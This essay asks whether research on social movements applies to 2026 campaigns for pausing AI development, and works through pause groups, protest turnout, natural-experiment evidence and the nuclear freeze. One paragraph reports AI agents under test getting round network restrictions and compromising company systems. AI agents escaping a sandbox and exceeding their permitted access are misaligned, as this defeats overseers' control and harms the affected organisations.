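# Do findings about social movements apply to campaigns about technical and speculative risks?

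## What movement research studies and what pause groups want

A social movement is a sustained, organised effort by people outside the normal channels of power to bring about or resist change. Sociologists and political scientists have studied such efforts closely since the 1960s. They have mostly asked why some people mobilise while others in the same position do not, and why only some movements get what they want. Their best-known cases are campaigns against harms the campaigners lived with, such as segregation, low wages and conscription.

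Since 2023, several small groups have campaigned for companies and governments to stop training more capable AI models, at least temporarily. They fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. A pause is a temporary halt to this training, by agreement, law or company decision.

Campaigners already look to older movements for guidance. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the call for a day of protest in October 2026, cites as an example the June 1982 rally in New York's Central Park, where it says one million people demanded a freeze on nuclear weapons. Lovely (2026) looks to the same movement for lessons in *Freeze AI!*. Whether such lessons apply to AI depends on whom the researchers studied and how closely the danger from AI resembles the harms those people faced.

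### Four explanations of why movements arise and succeed

The oldest explanation for movements is grievance, a wrong or loss that people believe they suffer and blame on someone or something. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), Ted Gurr wrote about relative deprivation, the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get. He expected more unrest where the gap was wider and more people felt it. But grievances are far more common than movements. Black southerners had lived under segregation for decades before the mass campaigns of the 1950s, so segregation alone can't explain when those campaigns began.

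John McCarthy and Mayer Zald started from roughly that objection in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977). They assumed that a society always has enough discontent to support a movement, while money, staff, skills and organisation vary. The civil rights movement fits this well because Black churches supplied it with meeting halls, leaders, collections and an existing network for spreading news. McCarthy and Zald also distinguished beneficiaries, who would gain directly if the movement succeeded, from conscience constituents, who give time or money but would not.

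Political opportunity means the features of a political system, such as allies in office or points of access, that make a movement more or less likely to succeed. In a 1973 article, Peter Eisinger compared protest in 43 American cities and found that it was most common where city government was partly open to outsiders. People had easier ways to be heard where government was fully open, and protest looked hopeless where it was fully closed. Doug McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) applied the idea to the civil rights movement. Migration out of the South had given Black voters influence in northern states that presidential candidates needed, which gave national politicians a reason to respond.

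The last of the four is framing. A collective action frame is a shared account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what should be done and why to join in. David Snow and Robert Benford argued in the 1980s that organisers have to build this account because bad conditions don't come with their own explanation. It succeeds to the extent that its intended audience finds it credible and personally relevant, which they call frame resonance. For example, one group might blame a factory closure on bad luck and another on a decision by named managers, but only the second account gives people a reason to picket.

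Most researchers now combine these four explanations, but some depend more than others on the harm itself. Resources and political opportunity concern organisations and governments, so a good treasurer or a friendly senator helps a campaign whatever it is about. Grievance and framing depend on what people feel and find believable. If the research applies less well to a danger that nobody has yet suffered, the problem should lie mostly with grievance and framing.

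### Most of the evidence comes from people who suffered the harm

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's *Poor People's Movements* (1977), a standard work, studies four movements: those of unemployed workers and industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. In all four, most of the protesters stood to benefit from what they demanded. Car workers occupied plants to win recognition for their own union, and mothers on welfare sat in at welfare offices to claim payments for their own households.

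The movement against the Vietnam War is a less clear case. Most of the people who died in the war were Vietnamese, and many American marchers were at no risk of having to fight. But the draft gave millions of young men a personal stake, and there is unusually good evidence that this affected their views of the war. In 1969 the government began using a lottery of birth dates to set the order of call-up, so chance decided which men were most exposed. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found in *Caught in the Draft* (2011) that men with low numbers, who were likely to be drafted, turned more against the war than men with high numbers.

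A low draft lottery number meant only that a man might be called up in the coming months, but it still changed his politics. That is a first reason to doubt that people are hard to move simply because a harm is in the future.

Researchers built and tested the main theories of social movements chiefly on people with firsthand experience of the wrongs they protested. But some have studied people who act for others or against remote dangers. McAdam wrote a book about the mostly white northern students who went to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters, and Benford did fieldwork in the nuclear disarmament movement.

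### Three ways a danger can be remote

Critics and supporters of AI campaigns alike tend to call the risk "speculative" and leave it there. The word runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Is the danger abstract or concrete? A concrete danger has a place and victims that a person can picture.
- Do people know of it through experts or through their own experience?
- Is the harm in the future or the present?

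| Danger | Abstract or concrete | Experts or experience | Future or present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Concrete: a reactor at a known site | Mostly experts, since people cannot sense radiation | Future near a working plant, present after an accident |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Concrete: a field, food in a shop | Experts, who dispute the critics' health claims | Exposure is present, the feared harm mostly future |
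| Climate change | Abstract as a global average, concrete as a flood | Experts at first, now partly experience | Mostly future in the 1980s, partly present now |
| AI loss of control | Mostly abstract | Experts, including staff of AI companies | Future, apart from limited incidents |

Nuclear power and GM crops show that a danger can be concrete and still need an expert to explain it. Protesters can stand at the fence of a reactor or the edge of a field, but they cannot see the danger they fear there. By contrast, the harm from a planned motorway lies in the future, yet residents need no scientist to tell them what six lanes will do to their street. Workers breathed in asbestos dust every day, and it took doctors to connect it with cancers that appeared decades later.

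People can also come to experience a danger they once knew about mainly through experts. When the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee in 1988 that global warming had begun, the public depended on scientists like him for nearly everything it knew about the subject. Many people have since lived through heatwaves and floods that they attribute to climate change, though they still need scientists to estimate how much warming contributed to any one of them.

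AI loss of control is near the remote end on all three questions, and some of the marchers know it. "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction," a 33-year-old said at a march in London in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak. He then cited the many experts who were warning of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, within a year or two. Irreplaceable's call for the October walkout also cites experts to support its case for extinction risk, quoting Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and current and former researchers at those companies.

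How distant the danger from AI seems can also vary. Yeni Şafak reports that in July 2026, AI agents under test got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a present event with an identifiable victim, but the public learned of it from companies and investigators, and nobody outside those groups felt its effects. An engineer who has watched a model get round a restriction would probably see the danger as closer in every respect than a member of the public would.

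### What the AI groups ask for

PauseAI is the most widespread pause group. A software entrepreneur founded it in the Netherlands in 2023, according to Sonntagsblatt's *"PauseAI": Kundgebung fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von KI*, and it now has national branches. It wants an international treaty that includes the United States and China and pauses work on the most powerful AI systems until there is broad agreement that they are safe and under democratic control.

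Stop the AI Race, led by the activist Michaël Trazzi, began marching in San Francisco in March 2026. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, drawing on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, says the group wants companies in China and the West to stop training larger and more capable models. Under the proposal, existing systems would stay in use, and researchers who now advance capabilities would move to narrow applications and safety.

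Other groups want longer-lasting bans. Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area group known for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, demands a lasting ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). ControlAI, a London non-profit, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that governments prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. It mainly lobbies legislators, so it relies more on normal political channels than the marching groups do.

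Pull the Plug asks for a procedure, legally binding citizens' assemblies in which ordinary people would decide how companies may develop AI. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started the group in Britain in late 2025. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* points out that earlier movements made the same demand about climate and economics, rarely with much success.

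Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions founded it. Its 18 partners for the October walkout include the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable attaches broader conditions to its "freeze" than PauseAI does to its pause. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* lists them as more public say in how people use AI, a share in the economic benefits, and stronger safety protections.

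The groups also differ about whom to ask, and they change their minds. In February the London marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. In September Stop the AI Race asked San Francisco's mayor to declare a local state of emergency and urged company employees to quit. By November it was addressing Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The choice of target affects how the idea of political opportunity applies, because an ally on a city council can do little for a campaign whose demand only two presidents can grant.

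### The marches of 2026

The main protests, with the best available figures, are these:

- London, late February: about 300 people at the peak, in Transformer's report, or 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count. PauseAI and Pull the Plug led them past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.
- San Francisco, March: about 200, at the first march of Stop the AI Race.
- San Francisco, July: over 200, between the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
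- San Francisco, Thursday 17 September: "dozens" according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), and about two dozen according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- Fifty US cities and campuses, Tuesday 20 October: Irreplaceable's walkout, which brought about two dozen people to OpenAI's office in San Francisco.
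- About 20 cities, Saturday 14 November: some 150 people in San Francisco and, by the organiser's count, 100 in Paris. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* calls it the fourth demonstration by Stop the AI Race since March.
- London, Saturday 21 November: "hundreds", whom PauseAI's British branch led from near the BBC to Downing Street, as Anews reports.

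Smaller actions followed Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* mentions protests in several places that day, besides the hunger strike. PauseAI's German branch announced a rally in Munich for 28 November.

These counts are rough. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, used "hundreds" for the July march that the San Francisco Chronicle put at just over 200, so the same word for London in November doesn't establish that the crowd had grown since February. Growth in London up to February is clear enough, since a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew only a few dozen people. There is no sign of growth in San Francisco between March and November, although the two smallest turnouts fell on working days and the protests spread to many more cities. All of these crowds were tiny compared with the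 1982 rally in Central Park. The February march was the largest AI protest in Britain up to then, and it was about one three-thousandth of the size that Irreplaceable claims for that rally.

Some of those who came also had concerns other than loss of control. In London in February, Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators angry about AI companies' use of their work, and many people worried about the water that data centres consume. At the October walkout, students at Florida A&M University talked about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that students in Colorado complained about classmates who cheat with AI and about a shrinking market for programmers. These harms are concrete, some are already present, and people can describe them without citing an expert.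 In press reports of the November march in London, by contrast, the marchers talk almost entirely about extinction and superintelligence. Campaigners disagree about whether gathering all these people under one demand helps a pause campaign.

Some AI protests are of the kind that researchers have always studied. In November 2026 parents, pupils and teachers rallied in seven US cities against Google's AI products in schools. Kelly Clancy, one of the organisers, told Mother Jones that she had logged in to her own children's school accounts to see what the software would let them do (*Stop stealing our imaginations*, 2026). Her coalition also wants a two-year pause on generative AI in New York City's public schools. The city had already enacted a one-year moratorium for many younger pupils. A little over a week before the rallies, Google had announced that its AI tools would be off in schools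 unless administrators turned them on.

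## What it takes for a finding to transfer

A finding transfers if it holds for a movement, country or issue where nobody has tested it. Campaigners rely on transfer whenever they borrow a tactic, but a finding may not transfer even when the original research was sound. For example, in cancer research in the late 1990s, a Boston team led by Judah Folkman reported that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours. Other laboratories could not repeat the result, even with drugs shipped from Folkman's lab, until their researchers travelled to Boston and learned how to store, handle and inject the drug.

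Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) argue in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* that most causes work only when other conditions are present, and that the people who discover a cause rarely know all of those conditions. For example, a match starts a forest fire only if it stays lit long enough and the leaves are dry, so someone who has only dropped matches in dry forests could overestimate how often matches start fires. Similarly, someone who has only studied marches about segregation or wages could overestimate how well marches work for other issues.

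### People, treatments, outcomes and settings

Methodologists discuss transfer under the name of external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, takes its definition from Shadish, Cook and Campbell: external validity is a matter of whether a cause still has its effect when the people, treatments, outcomes or settings change. In the case of AI protests, all four can change:

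- People: a march might move Americans who grew up with air-raid drills and do nothing for people who have never thought about AI.
- Treatments: the word "protest" covers both the huge nuclear freeze rally of 1982 and 200 people walking between offices in San Francisco.
- Outcomes: researchers often measure votes or answers to survey questions, while PauseAI wants a treaty.
- Settings: a tactic that works on a member of Congress with a seat to defend may not work on the Chinese government, whose agreement that treaty would need.

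Very little changes when a lesson from one march in London is applied to the next, but applying a lesson from the nuclear freeze campaign to a campaign for a pause on AI changes all four at once. If the lesson turned out to be wrong, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### Adjusting a result for a new population

Sometimes the difference between two populations is known and a researcher can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out the conditions under which this is legitimate. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there will probably differ. But if the treatment works equally well on a 60-year-old in either city, nobody needs to run a second trial. It is enough to take the Los Angeles result for each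 age group and average those results using New York's age shares:

$$\text{effect in new setting} = \sum_z (\text{effect within group } z) \times (\text{share of group } z \text{ in new setting})$$

The sum runs over every group z, which here means every age group. Pearl and Bareinboim write the same thing in terms of the probability of an outcome y after a treatment x:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

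The asterisk marks the new population, and "do" means that researchers assign the treatment instead of watching who happens to take it.

Suppose a protest raises support for a demand by 4 percentage points among people already familiar with the issue and by 0 among everyone else. In the country where researchers studied it, 70% of people are familiar with the issue, so the average effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 points. In a second country, only 25% are familiar with it, so the average effect would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.0 point. A campaigner there who used the 2.8-point figure would expect almost three times the true effect.

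Familiarity is an effect modifier in this example, a feature of people or settings that changes the size of an effect. The effect shrinks by almost two thirds, but the finding still transfers because the campaigner could have calculated the new figure in advance.

People have to be grouped by what they were like before the protest. If the protest itself makes people more familiar with the issue, the shares of familiar and unfamiliar people from before it are the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with a disease marker that lies between a drug and its effect on the patient. It matters for an obscure danger such as loss of control, because a march is largely meant to tell people that the danger exists.

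### When no adjustment helps

The calculation works only if the effect within each group is the same in both cities. This strong assumption often fails when the group label is a proxy for something else. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that skill tends to rise with age but doesn't itself change how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills when younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal scores will differ in age and so respond differently.

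The right correction depends on why the scores differ. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn faster, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the average may need reweighting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that researchers can't tell the cases apart from statistics alone and must also know how the difference came about.

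Familiarity with AI could easily be a stand-in of this kind. One person knows AI because she lost translation work to a chatbot, and another because he uses one every day and likes it. There is no reason to expect a march to affect them equally.

Suppose the invented protest was about rents, and it moved people familiar with the issue by reminding them of rent increases they had suffered. In the second country, the issue is a danger that people have read about but nobody has suffered. A quarter of the population is still familiar with the issue, so the formula still predicts an effect of 1.0 point, but the true effect is 0 because they have no such experience for the protest to remind them of. A publicity campaign that made everyone familiar with the issue would raise the predicted effect to 4 points and leave the true effect at 0.

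Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams and mark every mechanism that might differ between two populations. A researcher who has no reason to think the populations share any mechanism has to mark all of them, and then nothing learned in one population can be used in the other.

There are two reasons to doubt that movement research applies to AI. The first is that too few people have heard of loss of control. This makes effects smaller, but publicity can help by raising the share of people who know about the risk. The second is that people don't get angry about harms that haven't happened. If that is right, the mechanism behind the usual findings about anger and mobilisation is missing, and those findings are no guide to AI campaigns, however well known the danger becomes.

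### What the protest studies cover

In 2022, Social Change Lab, a research project run by James Özden and Sam Glover, published a summary of its literature review on the effects of protest. Özden had previously directed the campaign group Animal Rebellion and worked on strategy for Extinction Rebellion. Özden and Glover report that protests shifted public opinion and voting by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points in natural experiments, which are studies that use chance events such as the weather in place of random assignment. The best evidence comes from North America and Western Europe, and from protests about civil rights, climate change and social welfare. They found very little research on the Global South.

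They also rated the evidence as strong that protest can have short-term effects, medium for effects on voting, public opinion and media coverage, and weak for effects on policy, on policymakers' beliefs and over the long term. Pause groups most want a pause, which is an international policy, so their main goal is among the outcomes with the weakest evidence.

Özden and Glover doubted how far their findings would generalise. They asked whether we could learn much from research on climate protests even about protests for animal welfare, a much closer case than AI. They also found some evidence that protesters do better when the public already agrees with them, and a dispute about whether protest changes attitudes or only amplifies existing ones. If it mostly amplifies them, its effect depends on how much the public already agrees, and any estimate for AI would have to take that into account.

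The review has clear weaknesses. Özden said in reply to a reader that the search for studies had not been systematic. The review rated evidence as strong if there were seven or more supporting studies and medium if there were three to six, and it acknowledges that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A count also doesn't account for the quality of the studies or for results that arise by chance. If researchers ran 100 studies of a useless tactic, about five would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

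In *Do Protests Work?* (2025), the most detailed criticism, Michael Dickens argued that Özden and Glover trusted weak studies too much and were too quick to treat correlations as effects. Places with many protests may already have been moving towards the protesters' view, and statistical controls cannot fully rule that out. He therefore considered only natural experiments with real-world outcomes, and found only five. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

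Most of the five studies use rain to estimate the effect of protests. Bad weather keeps people at home, so researchers compare places where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry. If the protest mattered, later votes or opinions should differ between them. To check that the difference isn't due to something else associated with rain, researchers repeat the calculation with rain on days when nobody protested, which shouldn't predict later votes or opinions.

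In a study of the conservative Tea Party protests of April 2009, Andreas Madestam and colleagues ran this check on 627 other dates. Rain on the day of the protests had a larger effect than rain on almost any of those dates. A study of the first Earth Day in 1970 also passed the check. But when Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios studied the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, rain a month before the protests began had nearly as large an apparent effect as rain during them. They suggested this was because wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks. Dickens wasn't convinced and left that study out of his pooled estimate.

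That estimate is about 1.6 percentage points of vote share, based on the Tea Party, Earth Day and the 2017 Women's March. The Earth Day figure uses survey answers instead of votes. To see how much unpublished studies that found no effect might matter, he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one, and the estimate fell to 0.8 points. The estimate could also be too low, because rain doesn't keep everyone from marching.

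Dickens still accepted the review's ratings, and gave a 90% probability to the claim that protests work in certain contexts. He called a 2 to 5 point shift in voting a fair optimistic expectation, but even that seems generous given his own figures. The largest shift he lists, 5.6 points, is a loss of votes among white voters after violent protests in the 1960s. The two studies of peaceful protest he accepted that measured vote share found shifts of about 1.6 and 2.5 points.

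All five studies concern large, nationwide protests in the United States. Dickens points out that demands with that much support can't have been far outside what people considered politically acceptable at the time, and he suggests that a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. No natural experiment has studied protests by a few hundred people who want companies to stop training AI models.

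The Tea Party study shows what can go wrong when someone applies a finding without checking that the mechanism behind it is present. It estimates that each protester added about 12.6 Republican votes. Multiplying that by the 200 people who marched in San Francisco in March 2026 gives about 2,500 votes, but doesn't show which candidate would receive them. Rain on the day of the Tea Party protests reduced the Republican vote without increasing the Democratic one, so the protests probably brought existing supporters to the polls instead of changing minds. That mechanism needs a party or candidate who has taken up the protesters' cause. Where no candidate on the ballot supports a pause, even a larger march would not add votes in this way.

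### Arguing from past movements

Campaigners usually argue from history rather than from natural experiments. They reason that a tactic is worth trying again because a past movement used it and won. This kind of transfer is weaker because a single case provides no estimate of what would have happened without the tactic, and no separate effects for different groups, so there is nothing to put into the formula. The civil rights movement, for example, had churches, allies in Washington and a harm that its members lived with every day. We can't rerun the 1960s without one of these to see whether the movement's tactics would still have worked.

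The choice of cases makes this worse, because people argue from the movements they remember, which are mostly ones that won or at least grew very large. Irreplaceable uses the Central Park rally, and few organisers would put a forgotten campaign in a call to action, however similar it was to their own.

Suppose that 100 campaigns all held mass rallies and 10 of them got what they wanted. Someone who studies only the 10 winners will find a rally in every one and may conclude that rallies win campaigns. But the 90 losers held rallies too, so rallies don't explain the difference. The proportion of real campaigns that lose may well be high. When a reader of Social Change Lab's summary remarked that only a small minority of protest movements really succeed, Özden agreed that most don't do much, but said the best can be hugely influential. Asking experts which tactics work only partly solves the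 problem, because experts draw on many of the same well-known cases.

One clear historical case can still refute a claim that something never happens, for instance that people never mobilise against a harm they haven't suffered. A movement that had the supposed ingredients of success and lost anyway can be just as informative. It is safest to choose cases by how closely they resemble the AI campaigns, before looking at how they ended. By that standard, the protests against GM crops are a better guide than the civil rights movement, which far more people would think of first.

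### The transfer argument in five premises

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers would much rather list threats to a generalisation than state the assumptions that would justify it. Listing threats looks prudent, while a stated assumption gives critics something definite to attack. Debates about AI protest often go the same way. It is easy to say that AI is different, and much harder to say what would have to be true for the older research to apply. The argument that it does apply needs roughly these premises, which the sections below test in turn:

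1. People can mobilise without having experienced the harm. The Vietnam draft lottery offers some support, but the men with low numbers faced a personal danger within months. Loss of control has no call-up date, and it threatens nobody in particular.
2. A future risk can feel like an injustice. Many accounts of mobilisation depend on anger at someone who has done wrong. People may fear a possible catastrophe without feeling that anyone has wronged them yet.
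3. Public attention helps even when the issue is technically complex. It might instead produce brief alarm, followed by detailed negotiations that only companies and specialists can follow.
4. Movements can make good use of experts. Pause groups depend on experts to establish that the danger exists at all, so they are exposed if those experts disagree in public or work for the companies they are warning about.
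5. Campaigners can make their targets yield. A bus company that loses passengers can change its seating rules by itself. An AI company that stops training may simply fall behind its competitors, and a treaty needs several governments to agree.

Some tactics need fewer of these premises. Scientists who privately brief ministers rely mostly on the fourth and fifth, and could succeed even if the public never became angry. A mass movement for a pause, led by people who have suffered no harm and cite experts for their case, needs all five. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises aren't independent and most will turn out to be partly true, but it shows why somebody could find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

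## Grievances people feel and grievances they expect

Nobody has yet suffered a loss of control, so pause groups ask people to act on an anticipated grievance, a wrong or loss that people expect to suffer. How big a handicap this is depends partly on how much grievances matter to protest, which sociologists argued about for much of the 1970s.

### The dispute over grievances

Gurr's theory of relative deprivation did badly in early tests. In 1972, David Snyder and Charles Tilly reported that food prices and industrial output, their measures of hardship, did not predict how many people took part in collective violence in France in a given year between 1830 and 1960. Elections and government repression were better predictors. Seymour Spilerman found a similar pattern in the American riots of the 1960s. Once he accounted for the number of Black residents in a city and whether it was in the South,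 measures of local deprivation barely improved his predictions.

McCarthy and Zald suggested that organisers could create grievances. If they were right, an AI campaign with enough money and good staff could make people angry about loss of control even though nobody has experienced it.

The early tests don't support such a strong conclusion. Spilerman thought local conditions predicted so little because Black Americans shared many of the same frustrations wherever they lived. A grievance that exists in every city can't explain why some cities had riots and others didn't, but there might have been no riots without it. These studies didn't cover a campaign like PauseAI's, which starts with very few people who feel wronged.

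Snyder, Tilly and Spilerman also measured conditions instead of feelings. Two families can pay the same price for bread while only one thinks it is being cheated. In 2012, Heather Smith and colleagues combined 210 studies of relative deprivation. Its links with outcomes such as protest were often weak, but stronger when researchers had asked people whether they were angry or resentful as well as whether they were worse off. So grievances do help predict protest when people see their situation as unfair.

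Even a widely shared grievance leads only a small part of the public to protest. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed people in a Dutch community before and after a national demonstration against nuclear missiles in 1983. About three quarters sympathised with the movement's aims, one in ten meant to go, and 4% went. Across a whole country, 4% would still be a very large crowd, even though the harm people feared was entirely in the future.

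Loss of control seems to worry nearly as many people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about it. But the February march in London drew at most 500 people in a city of about nine million, or one in 18,000. McCarthy and Zald would explain part of this gap by noting that the Dutch peace movement could recruit through churches, unions and political parties, while the AI groups have nothing comparable. The rest probably reflects how strongly people feel, since telling a pollster that you are concerned takes almost no effort.

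### What predicts collective action

Psychologists have approached the question by studying the motives of individuals. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, of 182 effects. They looked at three motives and calculated how closely each went with collective action. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

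- Injustice, the belief that others treat one's group unfairly: 0.35
- Efficacy, the belief that the group can change its situation by acting together: 0.34
- Identity, how strongly people identify with the group: 0.38

Squaring the correlations shows that injustice is associated with about 12% of the differences between people in whether they act, and identity with about 14%. These are respectable figures for social psychology, and each motive still predicted action after the researchers allowed for the other two. Injustice was a better predictor when studies measured anger rather than only a judgement that something was unfair. Identity was a better predictor when it was political, such as thinking of oneself as a feminist rather than only as a woman.

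Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren published a larger meta-analysis in 2021, with more than 120,000 participants. They added moral conviction, a view that someone holds as a matter of basic right and wrong, and found that it predicted collective action, as did the original three factors.

Only injustice clearly depends on a harm. People campaign against factory farming out of moral conviction, without being harmed by it themselves. Anyone can come to identify with PauseAI by joining it. Efficacy, or whether action would work, is a serious problem for a group that needs a treaty between the United States and China, but it would be just as serious if the harm had already happened. Injustice requires a wrong, although the victim can be someone else. Loss of control over AI has no victims yet, so campaigners have to argue that taking the risk is itself a wrong.

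These correlations are limited evidence about what makes people protest. Many of the studies asked people what they intended to do, and most of the Dutch residents who intended to demonstrate stayed at home. Some of the causation probably runs the other way, because people who go on a march may come to identify with the movement afterwards. The 2008 meta-analysis covered groups with some collective disadvantage. Among people who already feel wronged, those who think protest works may be more likely to join in, but this doesn't show that telling people protest works would persuade those who have no complaint to join.

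But psychologists have studied some anticipated grievances, often in experiments on university students. A common scenario is a planned rise in tuition fees, which angers students before anyone has paid the higher fee. Like the draft lottery, though, a fee rise has a date and a responsible authority, and each student can work out what it will cost. Both cases suggest that a future harm can move people if it is definite enough.

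### Does a distant danger stop people acting?

Psychological distance is how far something seems from a person's own life in the present. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, whose theory of it is the best known, distinguish distance in time and space, social distance (whether it affects people like oneself) and how hypothetical something is. Many writers on climate change concluded that people did little about it because it seemed far away, and advised campaigners to talk about local floods instead of polar bears.

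The evidence for this advice is mixed. Alexa Spence, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed the British public and reported in 2012 that people who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in developing countries were also more willing to act, so harm to distant strangers seemed to motivate some of them.

In their 2023 review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute found that most people in opinion surveys already thought climate change was happening now and affecting places near them. Only a minority of the studies they reviewed clearly linked seeing climate change as closer to taking more climate action, and experiments that made it seem closer often did not lead people to do more.

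This weakens the claim that distance stops people acting, but it helps AI groups less than it might seem to. If nearly everyone already sees climate change as close, a real effect of distance would be hard to detect. Spilerman's cities had the same problem. The "action" in this literature is also mostly saving energy or supporting a policy, which demands much less than joining a march.

Loss of control would affect everyone, everywhere, and some campaigners expect it within a few years, so it isn't distant in every respect. It seems remote to most people because they doubt it will happen at all, and a picture of their own street under the control of machines is unlikely to change their minds.

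Trippenbach and colleagues, who work on public communication about AI, think that personal relevance matters a great deal. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with information that has no connection to their own lives. The paper defines the last of these, the self-reference effect, as a tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself, which falls far short of marching about it.

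The claim about death also has a weak basis. It comes from terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. When laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, they found no such effect. More direct evidence comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages about AI and found that existential risk did worst of all the themes.

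### The nuclear freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that people can mobilise against harms they have not suffered. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed, in her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Both sides would have kept the weapons they had. PauseAI's proposed treaty has much the same structure, since it would halt further development and need two rival powers to agree.

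The campaign started small, with a vote in part of western Massachusetts in November 1980. The proposal passed in 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. Well over a hundred Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. The New York march followed on 12 June, during a United Nations session on disarmament. Irreplaceable's figure of one million marchers is at the high end of the estimates, but even the low estimates are in the hundreds of thousands.

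That autumn, ten states and dozens of cities and counties voted on the freeze. About 60% of those who voted supported it, and Arizona was the only state to reject it. The measures were advisory, since no state can decide American arms policy.

Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but only after supporters accepted amendments that loosened it. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in the autumn, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one.

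Historians disagree about what the nuclear freeze campaign achieved. Lawrence Wittner gives it and its European counterparts much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control, which led to the 1987 treaty abolishing a class of missiles. Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that public pressure helped bring the Reagan administration to the negotiating table in 1982. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. Many also credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power after the campaign had peaked. David Meyer thinks sympathetic politicians in Washington adopted the freeze proposal and removed its substance.

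Knopf's version seems the easiest to defend because it concerns a decision made while the movement was growing, whereas the 1987 treaty had too many other causes. The campaign's effect on policy is disputed, but nobody disputes that millions of people voted, and hundreds of thousands marched, against a war that had not happened.

### Had Hiroshima made nuclear war familiar?

Trippenbach and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote. They say nuclear war was not remote from human experience in 1983. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, every schoolchild knew the images, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of Europe and Asia. Campaigners could therefore appeal to something people had experienced, which campaigners about AI cannot do.

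There was far more protest about nuclear weapons in 1982 than in the early 1970s, although fewer people remembered the war by then, so memories of the war don't explain the increase. Politics had changed. Relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed, Reagan was expanding the arsenal, and members of his administration talked in public about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. This gave people current decisions to object to and officials to blame for them.

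Americans are also an awkward example of people with first-hand experience of bombing. No enemy air force had destroyed a city on the US mainland, and by 1982 more than half of the population had been born after the war. Most of those who marched in New York must have known Hiroshima only from pictures, lessons and films. Many had grown up with air-raid drills and the Cuban missile crisis, so they had feared an attack without suffering one.

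The footnote contains a better argument than the one about memory. Hiroshima had shown that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, so the only open question in 1982 was whether someone would use one. With AI, the public has to take on trust both that AI systems could escape human control and that companies are likely to build such systems. People do have images of this from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but Trippenbach and colleagues reasonably worry that films leave audiences thinking of AI takeover as fiction.

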